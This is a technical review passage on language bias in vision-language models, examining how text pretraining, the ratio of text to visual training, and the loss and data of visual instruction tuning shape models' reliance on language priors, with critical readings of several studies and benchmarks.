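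The backbones followed the design of Llama 3 and had 340 million, 1 billion, 3 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Most experiments used the 3-billion-parameter backbone, trained on 30 billion tokens of text. To turn a backbone into an LVLM, Han and colleagues trained a projector on one million captioned images and then tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, including 1.5 million without images. They tested the resulting LVLMs on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting and judging spatial relations.

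They first varied the amount of web text from zero to 100 billion tokens. Larger backbones and more text generally led to better visual scores. Scores on reading text and charts depended much more on backbone size than on the amount of web text. On vision-centric tasks, the largest backbones kept improving with more web text, while the smaller ones soon levelled off.

Next, they trained 16 backbones on one source each, including code, mathematics, law, literature, food and web pages. The best vision-centric scores, all above 42%, came from backbones trained on either text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or text that describes visible things, such as writing on art and food. Web pages were the best source for general questions and for reading text and charts.

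Han and colleagues had a language model label passages from a pool of about 300 billion tokens to separate reasoning from visual description. Reasoning covered code, mathematics and science, while visual description covered objects, their properties and their spatial relations. They then trained backbones on text in which one category made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total. Visual scores rose steadily with the share of reasoning text up to about 75%. A small amount of visual description helped, but further increases added little.

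A finer search over 30 blends found the best average score, 32.7, with about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description. With 60% reasoning but only 5% visual description, the score was 31.9, and with 30% it was 31.6. A blend with 70% reasoning and 15% visual description did nearly as well as the best, at 32.6, and all 30 scores lay between 30.7 and 32.7. Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance.

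To find a practical recipe, they mixed six sources: web pages, encyclopedias, academic text, literature, mathematics and code. The mix that worked best for language tasks contained 33% reasoning and 22% visual description. Their balanced mix had more code and mathematics and much less literature, which raised reasoning to 52% and lowered visual description to 15%. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter backbones, one on each mix, for one trillion tokens each.

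| Benchmarks | Language mix | Balanced mix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 | +2.67 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 | +0.67 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 | +2.14 |
| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 | +0.28 |
| All 16 | 37.32 | 38.64 | +1.32 |

The balanced mix did better in every group, but about four fifths of the overall gain came from the two groups that Han and colleagues class as needing less reasoning. The smaller experiments would suggest larger gains in the other two, knowledge and vision-centric tasks. The balanced backbone was also the better language model by the end of training, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 7.49 compared with 8.72. Some of the visual gain may therefore come from better general language skills, but one run per mix is not enough to tell.

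Han and colleagues divide the visual prior into reasoning, which they trace to reasoning text, and perception, which seems to come from varied text. The best evidence for the link between reasoning and reasoning text is an experiment with three vision encoders. More reasoning text improved the reasoning-heavy tasks similarly with all three, whereas the perception results differed between encoders. When they removed the perception examples from the instruction data, they also found that perception depended more on that data than reasoning did.

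The evidence for the division itself is weaker. Across 105 backbones, general scores correlated with text-and-chart scores at 0.37, and knowledge scores correlated with vision-centric scores at 0.33. Correlations between scores from different pairs were close to zero or slightly negative.

They also asked the models to explain their answers and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in pretraining rose from 0% to 100%, the share of logically sound explanations rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%. The average length of the explanations rose from about 8 to 53 words, which Han and colleagues treat as a sign of deeper reasoning, although they acknowledge that training on code may simply encourage longer answers.

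In another test, they compared text-only backbones with separate vision models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. They checked whether captions that are close together in a backbone's representation belong to images that are close together in a vision model's representation. The agreement generally increased with the share of reasoning text in the backbone's training data, peaked at 75% and fell at 100%. Han and colleagues suggest that code and mathematics have a structure of parts and relations, as images do, but that a backbone trained only on such text lacks the vocabulary to connect that structure to visible things.

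### Helpful knowledge and wrong answers

Han and colleagues' experiments show that during text pretraining a backbone gains knowledge that is useful for visual tasks. The experiments measured capability, not the errors that priors cause, so they cannot show whether the text that raised the scores also made the models more likely to follow a prior over what an image shows. Han and colleagues also did not examine whether the backbones had learned social stereotypes about how people or things look.

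As with other benchmarks, a higher score may come partly from the language prior. Han and colleagues found that an extra round of instruction tuning without the images raised the overall score, with the largest gains on knowledge questions.

The results also apply only to adapter-style models such as LLaVA-1.5. In models that learn from text and images together from the start, researchers cannot easily isolate what came from text.

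Knowing what is usual can help a model with one picture and mislead it with another. *CounterCount* tested 16 LVLMs on pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as wheels. Accuracy was 91.6% when the number was usual and 49.5% when it was unusual. Most of the wrong answers to the unusual pictures were the usual number.

Like other behavioural tests, this one cannot show where the models learned the usual numbers. The number they expect does not always determine their answer, since they were right about half of the unusual pictures. They also relied more on the picture when the prompt warned that the number might be unusual or when they could reason before answering.

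## The gap in scale between text pretraining and visual training

A common explanation for language bias is that the backbone is trained on far more text than the images it is later trained on. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) describe an LVLM as a mixture of two distributions, one learned from text pretraining and one from visual training. They argue that the text distribution can dominate because visual training is much shorter, especially when the image is low quality or visual training did not cover its content well. They compare the model to a formerly blind person who still prefers to walk on tactile paving after a cornea transplant.

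Pi and colleagues added more and more noise to the encoder's output for a picture of a bear. The word "bear" became less probable, while "person", "man", "people" and "woman" became more probable and eventually overtook it. They interpreted this as text pretraining taking over. However, Bayes' rule predicts the same result for any model with a prior, regardless of how much text and how many images it was trained on. Noise brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the answer depends more on the prior. The experiment also cannot show whether "person" was probable because of the pretraining text or because many captions mention people.

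Zhao and colleagues make the same claim about scale and argue that, with so little visual data, only the first layers of the backbone adapt to images, while the deeper layers keep what they learned from text. They also propose a second cause that does not depend on the amount of text. The nearest words in text are usually the most informative, so a model trained on it may attend less to the image as its answer gets longer. They acknowledge that they could not confirm the source of the bias because they had no models with similar amounts of text and visual training.

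### Counting tokens and computation

LLaVA-1.5 sees about 1.22 million examples in its two visual stages. With 576 visual tokens each, that makes

1.22 million × 576 ≈ 0.7 billion visual tokens.

About 40,000 of the examples have no image, but leaving them out hardly changes the total. LLaVA-1.5's backbone is built on Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text, roughly 2,800 for every visual token. If LLaVA-1.5 had used Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio would have been about 21,000 to 1.

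The amount of computation can be estimated with a rule of thumb: training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For a backbone with 7 billion parameters, this gives

text: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations,

images: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (0.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The ratio is again 2,800 to 1, because the number of parameters cancels out. The estimate for images is rough. Including the words in the visual examples would raise it, while accounting for the backbone's frozen weights in the alignment stage, which save about a third of the work there, would lower it. Visual training ran for 26 hours on eight A100 processors, which could perform at most 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations in that time at their top speed of 312 trillion operations per second each. Text pretraining therefore took at least 360 times as much computation as visual training.

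Both ratios leave out the training of the vision encoder. Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *Let ViT Speak* that the large version of CLIP saw 12.8 billion samples. CLIP cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches, so it processed about 3.3 trillion patches, more than the number of text tokens in Llama 2's pretraining. The encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the backbone, so its training took only roughly 5.9 × 10²¹ operations.

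| What is counted | Text | Images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, LLaVA-1.5 | 2 trillion | 0.7 billion | 2,800 to 1 |
| Tokens, with a Llama 3 backbone | 15 trillion | 0.7 billion | 21,000 to 1 |
| Operations, 7B backbone only | 8.4 × 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2,800 to 1 |
| Operations, including the encoder | 8.4 × 10²² | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 14 to 1 |

LLaVA-1.5 as a whole has thus had a lot of visual training, but little of it taught the backbone to use the encoder's output. The scale hypothesis is about that part of the training.

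### Why a short visual training might leave the prior in place

Visual instruction tuning starts from the weights from text pretraining and changes them only as far as needed to fit its own examples. In LLaVA-1.5, the peak learning rate for instruction tuning is 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fiftieth of the projector's rate in the alignment stage. The learning rate scales each update, so a few thousand updates at this rate may leave much of what the backbone learned about bananas unchanged.

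The amount of text in pretraining does not change the best prediction for a context that includes an image. As the previous section explained, the lowest loss for a context C comes from p(t|C) = nₜ/N, where N counts only the occurrences of C. A photograph of a green banana followed by a question about its colour is a separate context, so text without images adds nothing to its count. If the photograph occurs in visual training with the answer "green", the best prediction for it is "green", however much text the backbone was trained on.

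Text matters because nearly every picture that users show the model is new to it. The model has to generalise from similar pictures or from the words of the question, and the words are the stronger cue if visual training has taught it too little about reading colours from visual tokens. On this account, what matters is whether the model had enough visual training to learn that skill, and the ratio of text to visual data is a poor measure of this. Doubling the text would double the ratio without removing anything the model had learned from images, although it might make the prior more confident.

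Some of the skill takes little training, since LLaVA-1.5 could already name the colour of a shirt after the alignment stage.

### The theoretical argument

*Words or Vision* contains a mathematical argument that the imbalance in the data leads models to favour text. It rests on these premises:

- The training set consists of N text-only examples and M examples with images. Each kind is an independent random sample from its own fixed distribution.
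- Training finds the weights with the lowest average loss over all N + M examples together.
- The loss is bounded, the weights are limited in size, and small changes in the model's output cause only small changes in the loss.

The average loss over the whole set is

[N/(N+M)] · L_text + [M/(N+M)] · L_image,

where L_text and L_image are the average losses on the two kinds of example. This differs from L_text by M/(N+M) times the difference between the two losses. If images are rare, the factor is tiny, so weights that minimise the overall loss come close to minimising the loss on text. The overall loss differs from L_image by N/(N+M) times the same difference, and this factor is close to 1. Low overall loss therefore guarantees little about images.

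The theorem turns this into upper bounds on the losses to expect on new examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are

L_text ≤ ε_text + [M/(N+M)] · ε_cross + G,

L_image ≤ ε_image + [N/(N+M)] · ε_cross + G.

Here ε_text and ε_image are the lowest losses the network could reach on text and image data, ε_cross is the largest difference between the two losses over all permitted weights, and G is an error that shrinks as the training set grows. If N and M are the token counts for LLaVA-1.5, the factor multiplying ε_cross is about 0.0004 for text and 0.9996 for images.

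The argument is weakest where it moves from bounds to actual losses. A guarantee that one loss is at most 1 and another at most 3 does not show that the second loss is larger. The term ε_cross also takes the worst case over all permitted weights, including weights that training would never reach, so the bound for images may be far above the real loss.

The premise about training does not fit most LVLMs either. Developers usually train them on text first and images afterwards, not on both together. In LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning, about 94% of the examples have an image. If N and M stood for the examples in this stage alone, the factor would be 0.06 for images and 0.94 for text, and the theorem would favour images. That reading is no better, because it leaves out what the backbone learned beforehand. The theorem is about the lowest overall loss, so it does not take into account where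 training started or what came last, both of which are central to the scale hypothesis.

Finally, a higher loss on examples with images would show that a model makes more errors on them. Showing that it favours text would also require evidence that these errors tend towards the answers the text suggests. The experiments in the same paper test this more directly.

### Experiments with conflicting text

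*Words or Vision* tested ten models on questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands of web pages. It paired each of 5,500 questions with three different texts, which made 16,500 test cases. One text supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer, and one had nothing to do with the picture. GPT-4o wrote the first two kinds for most of the tasks, and the irrelevant texts came from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

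To measure which source a model followed, they first asked each question with only the picture and with only the text. They kept the cases in which the two answers differed and then gave the model both. The text preference ratio is

TPR = p_text / (p_text + p_image),

where p_text and p_image are the shares of cases in which the model repeated its answer from the text or from the picture.

On photographs with a false text, LLaVA-NeXT 7B had a ratio of 86%, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 29%. It followed false texts almost as often as true ones. GPT-4o had a ratio of 27%, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 71%. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 10% and lost no accuracy. The ratio should be read together with accuracy, because Qwen2-VL 7B had a ratio of just 29% but its accuracy still fell from 86% to 51%. Many of its errors must have been answers that matched neither the one it gave from the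 picture alone nor the one it gave from the text alone.

The models tended to follow the text when they were confident in the answer from the text and unsure about the picture, and to follow the picture when the reverse was true. This resembles the weighing of evidence in the banana example, and it doesn't require a particular ratio of text to images. Phi-3.5 also followed the text more when the text came before the image.

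In the experiment most relevant to scale, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them without images. The rest were questions about photographs, some with no added text and others with a true, false or irrelevant text.

| Accuracy on photographs | No added text | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, before | 79% | 92% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, after | 77% | 88% | 71% |
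| Qwen2-VL 7B, before | 86% | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, after | 84% | 87% | 83% |

A thousand examples are less than 0.1% of the number in LLaVA-1.5's visual training, so they barely change the ratio of text to images. Yet they removed most of the damage from false texts. If the ratio itself caused the failure, such a small addition should not have fixed it. It seems more likely that the models could already interpret the images but lacked training examples that showed when to disregard the text.

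As the researchers increased the number of these examples, the rate at which LLaVA-NeXT followed false texts fell from 58% to 25%. The improvement carried over unevenly to other tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of text, the model's accuracy rose from 46% to 72% on web pages, from 51% to 56% on documents, and by less than one percentage point on mathematics.

The experiment concerns only deference to text in the prompt. The models may have learned to distrust added text while remaining just as likely to call a green banana yellow. The experiment therefore weakens the argument from scale as it applies to this deference, but it only suggests that language bias might be equally easy to change.

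### A model trained on both from the start

If a shortage of visual training causes the bias, a model that learns from text and images together should be less biased. Zhao and colleagues compared Chameleon, which Meta trained from scratch on a balanced mix of text and visual tokens, with LLaVA and EVE. EVE feeds images to a pretrained language model without a separate vision encoder. Chameleon spread its attention more evenly between text and image than the other two models did, and they cite this as support for the scale hypothesis.

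Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not whether its answers depend on the image. To test this dependence, Zhao and colleagues used a measure of language bias from *MMICL* (2023), which sorted questions from the school-science benchmark ScienceQA by hand into those that need the picture and those that do not. The measure is the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

| Model | Reported gap | Image needed | Image not needed |
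|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 18.79 | 37.33% | 56.12% |
| EVE | 22.80 | 45.33% | 68.13% |
| LLaVA | 16.06 | 72.84% | 56.78% |

Chameleon's gap is larger than LLaVA's, although it should be smaller if the hypothesis were right. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that balanced models have much less bias, but they concede beside this table that Chameleon still has substantial bias.

The LLaVA row looks wrong. It shows LLaVA doing better on the questions that need the picture, whereas the other two models did worse on them, as did all five models in *MMICL*. Someone probably swapped the two figures. If the row is correct as printed, the gap should be −16.06, and LLaVA would have no bias by this measure.

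Even with the figures swapped, the gap is hard to interpret, because the questions that need a picture may be harder even for a model that uses pictures perfectly. Overall ability also affects the gap, since a model that guesses on every question has a gap of almost zero. On the MMICL version of the test, random guessing scores 35.8% on questions that do not need the picture and 34.9% on those that do. If the same rates apply here, Chameleon beat guessing by about 20 points on questions that do not need the picture but by only about 2 points on those that do. For LLaVA, with its figures swapped, the margins would be 37 and 22 points. By this measure, Chameleon used the pictures less than LLaVA did, despite its balanced training. But Chameleon may just be a weaker model, and the three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of balanced training.

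The gap also varies widely among models that all began as language models. *MMICL* reports a gap of 21.7 points for Ying-VLM, 21.3 for InstructBLIP, 15.2 for Otter, 13.6 for Shikra and 0.9 for the MMICL model. InstructBLIP and MMICL both have about 12 billion parameters, and they scored almost the same on questions that do not need the picture (82.0% and 82.6%). On questions that do need it, InstructBLIP scored 60.7% and MMICL 81.7%. MMICL had extra training on prompts that interleave several images with text. Text pretraining evidently does not determine the size of the gap, and the kind of visual training can make a large difference.

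### Larger backbones

In two benchmarks, LVLMs with larger backbones relied less on text than those with smaller ones. One might expect the opposite, because larger backbones can store more of their training text and, in the text-only experiments of Yu and colleagues, larger models gave the memorised answer more often when the prompt contradicted it.

In *Words or Vision*, larger LLaVA-NeXT models had lower text preference ratios when given false texts. For photographs, the ratio was 86% for the 7B model, 74% for the 13B model and 68% for the 34B model. It fell more steeply for web pages, from 59% to 41% to 23%, and only slightly for documents, from 88% to 83%.

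*VLind-Bench* measures reliance on the language prior itself. Its main score, S_LP, covers only the situations in which a model passed the preliminary tests, so the number of situations scored differs between models. The table gives the maximum for each model, calculated from its pass rates for knowledge and commonsense bias.

| Model | Situations, at most | S_LP | Accuracy in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
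| InstructBLIP 7B | 50 of 302 | 14.6% | 21.0% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 109 | 57.8% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74 | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 150 | 61.1% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 217 | 58.6% | 46.7% |

The score jumps sharply from InstructBLIP 7B to 13B, but the lower score is based on at most 50 situations, and the difference over all cases is only seven points. S_LP no longer rises between 34 and 72 billion parameters. The LLaVA models also differ in more than size, since the 34B and 72B models have backbones from families other than Vicuna, and LLaVA-NeXT had different visual training from LLaVA-1.5. Small models can also do well. MiniCPM-V-2, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 68.1% after preference training.

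The ratio of text to images cannot explain a difference between two sizes of the same model. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, so LLaVA-1.5 has the same ratio at both sizes, in data and in computation.

*VLind-Bench* states that the cause is unknown, but suggests that larger backbones may overfit less to the examples in visual instruction tuning and so keep more of their ability to attend to the image. If that is right, part of the bias in small models comes from visual training itself, and more training of the same kind might not help. A simpler possibility is that larger models are generally better at interpreting images and following instructions. The vision encoders ranged from about 0.3 to 5 billion parameters, and their size showed no clear relation to the score.

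InstructBLIP also allows a rough comparison by amount of visual data, since it uses 129 million image-text pairs, about 230 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage. At 13B, InstructBLIP has a higher S_LP than LLaVA-1.5, as the scale hypothesis predicts. But the 7B version has the lowest score in the table, so a large amount of visual data did not keep it from relying heavily on the prior. The two families also differ in design, since InstructBLIP's backbone stays frozen throughout training.

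### Separating data, computation and order

The scale hypothesis combines three possible causes that can vary independently: the model trains on fewer images than words, visual training uses less computation than text pretraining, and it comes last. For example, repeating the same images adds computation but no new data, and mixing images into text pretraining changes the order even if the totals stay the same.

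Zhao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B for two passes through its visual data instead of one, which halved the ratio of text pretraining computation to visual training computation. The second pass made little difference to accuracy. With the most probable word chosen at each step, the model's score rose from 64.6% to 65.6% on MMBench, a general benchmark, and fell from 46.1% to 45.8% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the second pass changed the bias.

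Without changing the data, they also made the backbone compute attention to text and to visual tokens separately, and added a method that strengthens the image's influence while the model writes. The share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's image descriptions that mentioned things not in the picture fell from 47% to 28%. Such errors can have causes other than language bias, but the result shows that the amount of visual data did not set a fixed limit on how well the model could use images.

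The data ratio also depends on the amount of text. Han and colleagues raised the ratio by adding web text while keeping the visual training the same, and visual scores generally improved. A larger ratio therefore does not in itself make a model worse at visual tasks. It could still make the model more biased on unusual pictures, but their benchmarks did not test this.

Fang, Lan and colleagues made the most controlled comparison of training a vision encoder from a pretrained language model and from scratch. They trained two networks with the architecture of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B to write captions for images, using the same billion images and the same captions for both. One network started from the language model's pretrained weights and the other from random weights. The researchers then froze each network, attached it as the vision encoder to another language model and averaged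 the results on 14 benchmarks. The network that started from the pretrained weights scored 54.8, and the one trained from scratch scored 56.0.

Knowledge of language was no advantage, even though the task was to write text. Fang, Lan and colleagues suggest that a network that can already predict text can lower its loss on captions while making little use of the image, whereas a network without this knowledge has to get more information from the image. Consistent with this explanation, the version trained from scratch attended much more to the visual tokens.

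About nine tenths of the difference came from the six benchmarks on documents, charts and text in pictures. On OCRBench, which tests reading, the two versions scored 29.5 and 36.0. On general questions about pictures, they scored almost the same. This pattern also fits the explanation, since the words on a sign or the numbers in a chart are hard to guess from language alone. However, an average difference of 1.2 points between two training runs could partly be due to chance.

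The billion images in this experiment, at 196 patches each, make about 196 billion visual tokens, some 280 times as many as LLaVA-1.5 is trained on. The Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, so the ratio of text to visual tokens was about 180 to 1, compared with 2,800 to 1 for LLaVA-1.5. After this training, the version that began as a language model still attended mostly to the prompt. The starting point can apparently have an effect that a large amount of visual data does not remove. But Fang, Lan and colleagues tested the networks as encoders and did not ask them about counterfactual images, so it is unknown whether the version trained from scratch would also have given less biased answers.

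Researchers can also change the order without giving up text pretraining. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) trained models with different proportions of images and text and introduced the images at different points. For a model with one billion parameters, adding images when text pretraining was 80% complete gave average results on six tasks that were 2% better than adding them after it had finished. Models trained on images during pretraining also kept their performance on text. The order thus had a small effect on visual ability in this case, but, as with Chameleon, better results on visual tasks would not by themselves show that the model had become less likely to follow its language prior rather than the image.

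## What the loss and the data of visual instruction tuning teach

The content of visual training might determine how biased a model becomes, if the amount does not. Visual instruction tuning changes the backbone's weights, and the direction of the change depends on the loss and the answers in the tuning set.

### Two ways to lower the loss

For a question x, an image v and a target answer y with the tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the loss is

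L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

In LLaVA, Liu and colleagues include the marker that ends the answer among the answer tokens, so the model learns when to stop as well as what to write.

The sum equals −log p(y|x,v), and this probability can be split into two parts:

log p(y|x,v) = log p(y|x) + [log p(y|x,v) − log p(y|x)].

The first part is the logarithm of the language prior, and the part in brackets is the image contribution. Training can lower the loss by making the target answer more probable from the text alone, by making the image raise its probability further, or by doing both. An increase of 2 in either part lowers the loss by 2.

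The same split applies to each token, with the earlier answer tokens counted as text. In the answer "The banana is green, so it is not ripe yet", the model needs the image to predict "green". Once "green" is in the context, the text alone makes "not ripe" likely. The image can therefore contribute little to most tokens in a long answer, even if the answer as a whole depends on it.

### Where the gradient is large

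For every token k in its vocabulary, the network computes a raw score zₖ, called a logit. It then turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of −log p with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1, so training pulls this logit upwards with a strength of 1 − p. If the model already gives the target token a probability of 0.95, the pull is 0.05. If it gives the token only 0.20, the pull is 0.80, which is 16 times as strong.

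The loss does therefore emphasise tokens that the prior gets wrong, unless the image has already corrected the prediction. Suppose that an answer has 100 tokens, and that the model predicts 90 of them with a probability of 0.95 and ten with 0.20. The 90 easy tokens add up to a pull of 4.5 and the ten hard ones to a pull of 8. (How much the weights change also depends on the layers below, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

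A strong pull does not necessarily make the model use the image more. Suppose a model ignores pictures and always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "green" 0.05 when asked about a banana. Its tuning set contains 100 photographs of bananas, of which 90 are yellow, five are green and five are some other colour. Each yellow banana pulls the logit of "yellow" up by 0.10, and each of the other ten pulls it down by 0.90, so the total is 9 in each direction. These pulls cancel for any change that affects all the photographs equally, so the model can only lower its loss by distinguishing between them.

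Now suppose that half the bananas are yellow and half are green. The upward pull on "yellow" is 5 and the downward pull is 45. The model can lower its loss without using the images, by becoming less confident that bananas are yellow. If it moves to 50% for each colour, its average loss falls from 1.55 to 0.69. It needs the images only to reduce the remaining 0.69.

In general, if a token is the target in a fraction f of N similar examples, and the model gives it the probability p regardless of the image, the net pull on its logit is

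N · (f − p).

As in text pretraining, the pull disappears when p equals f. Until then, part of the training that corrects wrong predictions teaches the model how frequent each answer is.

### Format, length and common answers

A model can also learn the format of the answers without the image, and the format can matter more than the content. Suppose a backbone usually answers in full sentences and begins with a bare colour word only 2% of the time. When it does, the word is "green" 36% of the time if the model has a picture of a green banana, and 5% of the time if it has no picture. The target answer in the tuning set is just "Green". After tuning, the model uses the one-word format 98% of the time but is no better at recognising colours.

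| Probability of "Green" | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.007 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 |
| After learning the format | 0.98 × 0.36 = 0.353 | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 |

In both columns, the log-probability of the target rises by ln 49 ≈ 3.89. Learning to recognise the colour well enough to raise the 36% to 95% would instead have raised it by only 0.97. Learning the format lowers the loss four times as much, although the model still answers "Yellow".

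The tuning set of LLaVA-1.5 has strong regularities of this kind. According to Liu and colleagues, about 244,000 of its 665,000 examples come from datasets whose questions end with a request for a single word or phrase. Another 66,000 require the letter of an option as the answer. Some answers are also far more common than others, such as "2" for "how many" questions in VQA v2.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of format while developing LLaVA-1.5. The first LLaVA was trained on few yes-or-no questions and tended to answer "yes" to them. It scored 809.6 on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about pictures. Adding VQA v2 to the tuning data raised the score to 1,197.0. Adding the request for a single word or phrase raised it further to 1,323.8, although the images and answers were the same. With the request, scores fell slightly on the other two benchmarks, from 47.0 to 46.8 on GQA,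 which has short answers, and from 27.7 to 26.3 on MM-Vet, which tests conversation.

A model can also overfit to an answer format. When asked to explain in detail whether a scene was unusual, InstructBLIP answered only "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this to prompts that did not make clear how long the answer should be, and to the frozen language model, which meant that the visual tokens had to control the answer's length as well as convey the picture.

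Liu and colleagues also tuned LLaVA-1.5 on random samples of its data. With half of the examples, it kept more than 98% of its performance. This would be expected if much of the tuning is learning regularities that a smaller sample also contains. But the visual content of the examples may be as repetitive as the text, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

### What happens to the two parts during tuning

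Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tracked how the probability of the target answers changed while they tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B. They compared the model with its own state before visual instruction tuning, once with the image and once without it:

R = log p_after(y|x,v) − log p_before(y|x,v),

B = log p_after(y|x) − log p_before(y|x).

R, the multimodal gain, and B, the text-only gain, rose almost together. Chen and Li call this "strong quantitative evidence that the model's improvement is text-driven", and they define language bias as B. If they are right, the bias grows during visual training itself, so text pretraining does not fully explain it.

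Subtracting one gain from the other shows what the curves measure:

R − B = image contribution after tuning − image contribution before tuning.

Suppose an answer's log-probability before tuning is −12 with the image and −14 without it. The image contribution is 2, so the image makes the answer about 7.4 times as probable. The table shows three possible results of tuning.

| Result of tuning | With image | Without image | R | B | Image contribution |
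|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | −6 | −8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Image matters more | −4 | −10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Image matters less | −6 | −6.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.5 |

Chen and Li's curves resemble the first row. The image's contribution hardly grew, but the image makes the answer 7.4 times as probable after tuning, as it did before. It is fair to call the improvement "text-driven", but the model's answers still depend on the image.

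Equal gains can also be harmless. In the one-word example, R and B are both 3.89 because the model has learned to answer in the requested format. If that gain were called "language bias", learning to follow instructions would count as becoming biased. R and B are also weak evidence of whether the model answers correctly, because they include only the target's probability. To answer "green", the model must make it more probable than "yellow", whose probability is in neither R nor B.

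B is also zero by definition at the start of tuning, however strong the prior already is, so it cannot show how much of the prior came from text pretraining. For example, B would start at zero both for a backbone that assigns 90% probability to bananas being yellow and for one whose pretraining text never mentioned bananas.

Chen and Li also argue that language bias is minimal before visual instruction tuning. Their evidence is one description of a person on a frozen lake, written in short, simple sentences. Several of these sentences would fit almost any photograph, such as the statement that it was taken with a digital camera and has a high resolution, so they look more like a sign of a language prior than of its absence. The backbone of LLaVA-1.5 is also still an unchanged Vicuna at this stage, so it has all the expectations that Vicuna learned from text.

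R and B are totals for whole answers, so they can hide opposite changes in different words. For example, the image's contribution to "green" might rise by 2 while its contributions to twenty other words each fall by 0.1. R and B would then be equal, even though the model had become better at recognising the colour.

The data themselves limit how far the image contribution can grow. If a model matched the true answer frequencies perfectly, both with and without the pictures, its average image contribution would be the mutual information

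I(y; v | x),

which measures how much the picture reveals about the answer to a given question. With 90% yellow bananas, 5% green and 5% of one other colour, this is at most 0.39 per answer, even if every picture is perfectly clear. With half yellow and half green, it is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A flat image contribution could therefore mean that the model has failed to learn from the pictures, or that the answers in the tuning set require little more from them than the model could already extract. Chen and Li's curves fit both explanations.

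### Is the loss or the data responsible?

Chen and Li attribute the bias to the training objective, which maximises the probability of the answer given the image and the question. They support this with two further experiments.

In the first experiment, they froze the vision encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT 3B. The model became worse at several tasks, with its TextVQA score, for instance, falling from 56.1% to 54.5%. Yet the text-only gain developed in almost the same way as before, so the encoder's ability to adapt probably doesn't control the gain. This result doesn't single out the objective as the cause, because the tuning data stayed the same too.

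Chen and Li designed the second experiment to rule out the tuning data as the cause of the bias. They added 160,000 captions from PixMo, a collection written by people, to the tuning set of LLaVA-1.5 7B. The penalty on B that they had developed to reduce the bias still improved the results, and they conclude that the problem does not depend on a particular dataset. However, even without the penalty, the captions reduced the share of answers with hallucinations on the benchmark MMHalBench from 59% to 52% and raised the score on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, from 50.1% to 57.6%. Some of this improvement may simply be due to more training. Chen and Li report only benchmark scores for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the captions also changed the balance between R and B.

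The objective and the data are hard to separate. The loss does not distinguish between gains from the image and gains from text alone, so the objective permits both. How much a model can gain from text depends on how predictable the answers in the data are without the image. In the example with 90% yellow bananas, a model that already knew the frequencies had nothing left to gain from text, although its objective was the same.

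### Answers from a writer that could not see

The first LLaVA's tuning data came from a text-only language model, GPT-4. Liu and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For each one, they gave GPT-4 captions written by people and a list of objects with the coordinates of a box around each, such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]". They never gave GPT-4 the photograph, but they instructed it to "answer all questions as you are seeing the image".

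GPT-4 used these texts to write 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning exercises. People wrote only a few examples for it to imitate.

In one case, the captions describe people trying to fit luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park, and the list of boxes includes two backpacks. GPT-4's description places one backpack "near the left rear wheel", but there is no wheel in the captions or the list of boxes. GPT-4 must have inferred the wheel's position from the coordinates and what it had learned about cars. The guess may be right, but LLaVA learns to produce such statements as if they were observations. Visual instruction tuning can therefore pass on the language prior of the model that wrote the data.

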